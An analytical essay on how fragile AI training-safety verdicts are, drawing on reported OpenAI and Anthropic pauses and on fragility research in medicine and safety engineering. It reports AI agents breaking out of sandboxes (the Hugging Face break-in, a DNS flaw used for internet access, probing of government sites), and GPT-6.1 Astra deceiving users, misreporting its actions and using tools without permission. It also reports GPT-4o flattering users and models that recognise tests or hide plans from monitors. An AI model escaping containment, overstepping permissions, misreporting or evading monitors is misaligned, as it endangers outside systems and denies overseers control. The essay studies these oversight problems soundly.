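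The estimate depends on which models it includes. Based on public models alone, thezvi thinks one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That reading no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also notes that adding the latest internal releases raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The verdict also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, then AI alone has made it 1.6 times as fast. At that share, AI alone would have doubled the pace only if total progress were about 2.7 times as fast, which is within METR's interval. Researchers who agree on the data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

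This judgment is knife-edge in the sense that its margin is small, because the threshold lies well inside the interval. A better argument won't help much unless it narrows the interval or settles what counts as AI's contribution, and outsiders can't do either with the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as accepting that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

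### OpenAI's pauses

According to its records, OpenAI changed its judgments about training several times within three months. The first change came immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided for each kind of work whether it could resume. A single event triggered the pause, but that event was strong evidence because OpenAI could see that models had got out and what they had done.

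On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, prompted by the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. It used the time to test its research environments with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

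The largest planned run had a different condition for restarting. OpenAI held it back while it ran smaller training runs to see how the models behaved, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. The company's later *Path to Astra* post gives August 28 as the restart date. OpenAI therefore judged the evidence of alignment sufficient within ten days of the announcement, but it had not said publicly how much would be enough, so an outsider can't tell whether the run passed by a wide margin or only just.

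Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's pause came days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two companies acted more alike than their statements suggested, and both treated whether to pause as a question about particular kinds of training rather than training in general.

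The third pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site that summarized the company's November account. InfoCom adds that in one of the incidents behind the pause, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

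The Associated Press gave another explanation at the time, linking the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. It reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. If the company's later account is right, one finding was enough to cause the pause, but if the earlier incidents also counted, several findings supported it. In both versions, the sandbox had already failed once in July.

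In August OpenAI had described new network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised workload or service could not reach the internet by itself. The September incident shows that a safety case written in August would have needed one of its main subclaims revised within five weeks. It doesn't show that the finished design was wrong, because OpenAI had only started to put the controls in place.

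OpenAI has since made its safety verdicts easier to reverse. IT Home describes a "Control Room" that can stop models from producing further output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. A company that can stop a run quickly can start with a less certain verdict, as long as monitoring detects problems before they do serious damage. OpenAI also concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. This adds a safety margin, because the case for a run no longer depends on the model using the connection safely.

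### A safety case before each run

On September 28, while the pause was still in effect, OpenAI published its proposal for training safety cases. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run, as 卜 reports. If nobody answers a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run pauses automatically. Under the proposal, a single failed subclaim can reverse the verdict of a safety case.

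The review also favors stopping, because a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each hold a veto. Suppose each would wrongly veto 10% of safe runs and miss the danger in 30% of unsafe ones. If their errors are independent, 27% of safe runs would be vetoed, and all three would miss the danger in only 2.7% of unsafe runs. If they all rely on the same mistaken passage in the safety case, however, they could all miss it in as many as 30%.

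The dissent report is supposed to prevent this. Its author must also estimate the risk separately, and auditors must have enough access to check the documentation. These steps help most if the dissenter has other evidence, such as the results of a new attack on the sandbox. A dissenter who only rereads the original document can find a bad inference but will probably miss a path that the document leaves out.

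OpenAI's guidelines also address evidence that could mislead every reviewer at once. They say developers should track whether models recognize they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block the run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewarding certain reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans. The guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

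The proposal leaves reviewers to decide the hard question of how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers could agree that the sandbox has a 2% chance of failing and still vote differently. If OpenAI published the training team's and the dissenter's risk estimates for each run, readers could see how far apart they were and whether the verdict depended on the difference.

### Two releases

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but reversed the decision before customers received the model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. In tests, the model deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra did and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this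 might be unsafe.

These two findings agreed, although both came from OpenAI's own testing. A model that exceeds its permissions is more dangerous if it also misreports what it did, because the user may not notice. OpenAI has not published the size of either regression or said which other tests the model passed, so readers can't tell whether one finding would have been enough. Comparing the model with its predecessor made the decision easier, because OpenAI only had to establish that the new model was worse than one it already sold, not how much deception is acceptable in general.

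Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hopes to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A company with no recent model to sell would lose more by being equally cautious, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under greater pressure.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28. In a postmortem that May, it said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the favorable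 results.

Several findings had supported the release, but they shared a weakness. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also measured whether users liked the model, so flattery can improve both the reward and the trial results. Adding more users to the trial would have made the result look more certain without making it more accurate. The testers' vague impression was the only evidence about the actual problem.

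The reversal took three days because millions of people were using the model and supplied far more evidence than the testers had. The model's behavior was the same as before the release. The question seems to have been a clear one that OpenAI had no test for, rather than a close one. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over concerns about behavior even when its trials with users looked good. Its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits that commitment, although by then OpenAI had tests that measured the problems.

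### Which cases become public

Companies choose most of what outsiders learn about these decisions. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters on its contractor platforms but redacted an entire incident that Mythos 5 described as among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out. METR's reviews help because METR sees material that the public doesn't, but it depends on the companies for access.

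Reversals also get more attention than approvals. If a company approves 100 training runs and later stops four, the company announces those four and the press reports them, while most of the other 96 go unmentioned. Counting published cases would therefore greatly overstate how often verdicts change. It could also miss verdicts that should have changed but didn't because nobody looked for the problem, as with Anthropic's filters before April 2026.

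Some apparent reversals may have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Thezvi suggests it could be too dangerous to release or could simply specialize in internal work. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and denied that safety incidents were the reason.

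A verdict can also change because the evidence changed a lot. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model can escape its sandbox, then sees evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the model can escape as if it can't. The chance rises to 91%, which should change the verdict under almost any threshold. The Hugging Face attack was evidence of this kind. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" may be closer to a knife-edge, since the company thought its arguments still supported the old rating and its senior staff disagreed.

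To measure how often verdicts are fragile, researchers would need a record of every decision, including uneventful ones, with the estimated risk and the threshold written down beforehand. OpenAI's proposed safety cases could provide part of this record if the company kept each version with the dissent report and the reviewers' votes. Researchers could then count how often a single objection changed the outcome and how large the objection was.

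## How fragile well-supported verdicts are in medicine and safety engineering

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people reach the truth by combining many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They support this with a calculation for a hypothetical drug, for which ρ is 4. Researchers in medicine, social science and safety engineering have measured how easily real verdicts change.

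### How many patients a verdict depends on

Doctors usually call a drug trial's result statistically significant if its P-value is below 0.05. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. The fragility index is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to lose significance. To find it, a statistician takes the group with fewer events (such as heart attacks), changes one patient's outcome from no event to an event, recalculates the P-value, and repeats this until the P-value reaches 0.05.

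*The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the fragility index with two invented trials. In the first, 1 of 100 patients on drug A has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo, and P is 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group raises P to 0.06, so the index is 1, although drug A would still appear to prevent 78% of heart attacks. In the second trial, 200 of 4,000 patients on drug B have heart attacks, compared with 250 of 4,000 on the placebo. P is again 0.02, but one more heart attack makes no real difference. By the same method, it would take nine more in the drug group for the result to lose statistical significance.

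If each patient's outcome is a subclaim, ρ ranks the two trials the other way round. For drug A, misrecording any one of the 99 treated patients without a heart attack could reverse the verdict, so ρ is at least 99. An error rate of about 1% per patient is enough to reverse it if exactly one of them is always misrecorded. For drug B, misrecording any nine of 3,800 patients could reverse the verdict, so ρ is at least 422, and an error rate of about 0.24% is enough. But all nine errors would have to be missed heart attacks in the drug group. In a blinded trial, the people recording outcomes do not know who took the drug, so their mistakes should affect both groups about equally and largely cancel out. Blinding makes the verdict much safer without lowering ρ, because ρ is calculated for the worst pattern of errors.

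Walsh and colleagues calculated the fragility index for 399 trials that reported a significant result in their abstracts and appeared in five leading medical journals between 2004 and 2010. The median number of patients was 682 and the median index was 8. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost contact with, in 53% the number lost was greater than the index.

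A trial of magnesium injections in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks reported 24% fewer deaths, but the result was fragile, with a P-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Walsh and colleagues also cite earlier research on treatments whose first trials had reported significant effects. Later evidence showed that 16% of these treatments did not work and another 16% worked substantially less well than reported.

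The main objection to the index is that it adds little to the P-value. In the survey, the median index was 3 for trials with P-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 for those below 0.001. Trials also tend to finish near the significance threshold because researchers have reasons not to recruit more patients than they need, as each extra patient costs money and takes on the risks of an unproven treatment. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, call for a better interpretation of the index in orthopaedics.

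The Bottom Line's *Fragility Index*, a guide for critical care doctors, points out that the index also ignores when events happened. A drug that delays deaths may have a clear effect even if almost as many patients have died by the end of the trial as without it. This helps explain why 40 of the 399 trials had an index of 0, meaning they lost significance as soon as Walsh and colleagues applied their standard test. The original researchers had used the timing of events in 28 of those 40.

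Comparing a trial's fragility index with the number of patients lost to follow-up can also mislead. The index shows how many outcomes would have to be different for the result to lose statistical significance, but not how likely that is. If one patient in ten has an event, about one of nine lost patients would have had one. The lost patients may also come from both groups. When Walsh and colleagues counted only those lost from the group with fewer events, the share of trials that had lost more patients than their index fell from 53% to 43%.

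None of this refutes the claim about drug trials, which is about a majority of studies rather than any one study. In that argument, each trial is a subclaim, and a fragile trial is a subclaim with a high chance of being wrong. The verdict could still be stable if many trials agree and their errors have different causes. But doctors don't usually count trials this way. The large magnesium trial had about 25 times as many patients as the earlier one, so if doctors had weighted the two by size, the verdict would have depended almost entirely on the large one. An argument that depends on one decisive piece of evidence has a ρ of 1 at that split and is as reliable as that piece.

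Developers could calculate a similar index for an AI evaluation. Suppose a company requires that fewer than 10% of 400 responses be harmful, and a judge model finds 36 harmful ones. Four changed verdicts would make the model fail, so the index is 4. Unlike the survey of trials, this example has a measured error rate to compare with the index. At the rates Weng and colleagues found, their reworded policies would reverse 17 to 35 of the 400 verdicts. Even if the true number were lower and some reversals canceled out, a slightly stricter judge could easily add four more harmful verdicts than it removed.

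### Different analysts, the same data

Even when nobody disputes the data, researchers have to decide which cases to exclude, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), from a project led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, tested how much these decisions matter. The project took a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, stratified to cover different kinds of research, and chose one claim from each. For each claim, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the original data to answer the original research question, using methods they chose themselves. In total, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses, according to a press release on the German science news service idw.

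The original conclusion held in 74% of the reanalyses. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. The size of the effect varied more. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original result on Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With a tolerance four times as wide, the share was 57%. Many conclusions therefore held even though the estimate changed, as one would expect when the effect is well away from zero.

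For debate, the distribution of agreement across claims matters more than the 74% average, which could describe two very different situations. If about three quarters of the analysts agreed with the original conclusion on every claim, and each analysis counted as one vote, ρ would be 0.74 / 0.24, or about 3. Arguments with that ρ could work in a debate with few splits. But the analysts could also have unanimously accepted the original conclusion on most claims and almost all rejected it on the rest. Nearly every claim would then have a stable verdict, and some of the published verdicts would be wrong.

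The analysts also all used the same data, so if the original researchers measured the wrong thing, 500 reanalyses would not reveal it. The result shows how much analysis alone can change a conclusion, but it doesn't account for measurement errors. It also comes from social and behavioral research, where effects are often small and there may be many reasonable ways to define a variable. Whether a model's exploit works is much less open to interpretation.

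This method would be easy to apply to AI if companies shared their records. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from one team, which changed only its treatment of cheating. Outside analysts with the same records might have made other choices, such as leaving out faulty tasks or fitting a different curve. The records would not change when the company released its next model. The joint testing exercises by government institutes compared judges' labels for the same agent records, but a study of this kind would also compare analysts' conclusions.

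### Calculating confidence in a safety argument

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' published examples, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way, two because their inventors had published no reproducible example and one because its example was unsuitable.

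One method scores each claim on how well the evidence supports it, how strongly the evidence counts against it, and how much uncertainty remains. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a safety case with 21 hazards. Separate mathematical proofs supported the claims that engineers had eliminated each of the first 20. When all the evidence was good, the overall safety claim scored 0.801 for support.

Graydon and Holloway then lowered the support for the 20th hazard's proof from 0.8 to 0.05, making it almost worthless. The support for the overall claim fell only to 0.765, far above the uncertainty of 0.096, so the method still rated the argument acceptable. That rating was implausible, since a single uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident. Next, they described the first 19 hazards as one hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The support fell to 0.079, the uncertainty rose to 0.868,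 and the argument became unacceptable.

The value of ρ also depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. If all of them must be under control, ρ is 21 with the original list and 3 with a shorter list that merges 19 of the claims into one. With a 2% chance of error (ε) on each claim, the conclusion's maximum chance of error falls from 42% to 6%. This improvement is real only if the merged claim is as reliable as each of the 19 it replaced. If their errors never occur together, the merged claim could be wrong 38% of the time, which would bring the maximum back to 42%. A developer can therefore lower ρ by writing broader subclaims, but a debate over the broad claim would split it into its 19 parts in the next round. Reviewers comparing two safety cases should look at ρ × ε, not ρ alone.

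Another method had the opposite fault. One of its inputs was the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering this input from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Varying it would make the argument look very stable, but only because the formula gives almost no weight to a subclaim on which everything else depends.

There was very little evidence of how accurate the methods were, and the best came from an experiment in which 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student assessed the same conclusion again, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. Trained safety engineers might be more consistent, and Graydon and Holloway doubted that a few examples judged by students could represent safety cases in general. But if professional reviewers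 were only this consistent, a verdict would need a margin of more than a point to hold up in a second assessment.

These findings apply directly to AI because the errors come from how the methods combine numbers, not from the systems being assessed. A company that reported 95% confidence in the safety of a training run could have the same problems with merged hazards and masked evidence. Graydon and Holloway did not show that safety cases are unreliable, and they allowed that the methods might still have some value. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. They recommend assessing separately how well the evidence supports the claims, the reasons to doubt them, and the doubts that remain.

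### When a second argument adds little

Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate arguments, called legs, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. A former British defense standard suggested using a mathematical proof that the software is correct as one leg and statistical testing as the other. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* compares this with building diverse backups into a system.

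Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modeled one expert's beliefs about whether a piece of safety software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The argument for this claim has two legs. The first is a proof that the program meets its specification, the document that defines what it should do. The second is thousands of tests without a failure. The proof gives little support if the specification is wrong, and the tests give little support if the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct, is wrong. The expert may think that these two mistakes tend to occur together.

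Littlewood and Wright gave the expert different starting beliefs and calculated the resulting confidence in the claim after each kind of evidence. The table shows three cases, and the starting figure for the first can be calculated from their model.

| Effect of using both legs | Confidence before any evidence | Proof only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much more confidence | 80% | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
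| Tests add almost nothing to the proof | 59.1% | 67.018% | 70.8% | 67.025% |
| Proof lowers confidence from the tests | 80.0% | 96.6% | 99.96% | 96.7% |

In the first case, the second leg cuts the doubt from 12% to 4.5%. If the legs were independent, multiplying their doubts would give 1.4%, so two legs can be far from independent even when the second one reduces doubt.

In the second case, the expert believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too. After the proof, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the specification. The tests cannot reduce this doubt, because a faulty oracle would pass the program anyway. Nearly 20,000 successful tests therefore raise confidence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

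In the third case, adding a successful proof to successful tests makes the expert's doubt about the safety claim almost 90 times as large. The expert starts out almost sure that the specification is right but sees only a 1% chance that the program has no faults. Littlewood and Wright assume that a program will always pass a check against a wrong specification, so a wrong specification explains the successful proof better than a perfect program does. The expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after both the tests and the proof. Since a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, the successful tests then count for much less.

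This can happen even though ρ is 1 when either leg is enough to support the conclusion. The calculation of ρ treats each subclaim's chance of error as fixed, but new evidence can change what a judge believes about the other subclaims. A prover that adds an argument to make its case more stable could therefore raise ε.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that this happens with real experts. They found the third case by searching for unusual combinations of beliefs, and some of its numbers are implausible, including the near-certainty about the specification. Their assumption about wrong specifications is also deliberately pessimistic. They conclude that two legs often help, but engineers cannot assume they will.

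Alignment tests and monitoring of everyday use could form two legs of an AI safety case. A model that recognizes when people are watching it could undermine both, just as a wrong specification undermines both the proof and the tests. A perfect record could then lower confidence, if reviewers had expected a valid test to find at least a few problems. METR reasons the same way when it warns that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. The expert's low expectation of perfection in the third case fits AI models well, but the near-certainty about the specification does not, since nobody has a complete specification of how an AI model should behave.

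### Long records and short-lived models

The magnesium verdict changed because researchers could test the same substance again three years later, in a much larger trial. A company may replace an AI model several times in three years, so a large follow-up study could end after customers have stopped using the model it tested. The results would help with the next model only if the two behaved alike. But random error is easier to reduce in AI testing than in medicine, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and run it thousands of times on the same task, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

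Repeated tests support a claim about everyday use only if they resemble everyday use. Littlewood and Wright mention that, on simple assumptions, 4,602 tests without a failure justify 99% confidence that software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A company could quickly run that many short tests of a chatbot. But the calculation assumes that the test inputs match those the software will receive in service, an assumption they call unrealistic even for ordinary software. An AI model may also respond differently because it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. The count would have to start again after any update that changed the model's behavior.

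Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to check a method for measuring confidence in safety cases. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. So should different acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems with high scores should also have fewer accidents. This third check is difficult even in established industries, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. AI developers have had several serious incidents within a few months, but the incidents involved different models with different safeguards.

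The first two checks do not need a history of accidents. A developer could give three teams the same evidence about a model, ask each to write its own safety case, and have a separate group of reviewers judge all three. This would show whether the verdict depends on which team wrote the case or which reviewer read it.
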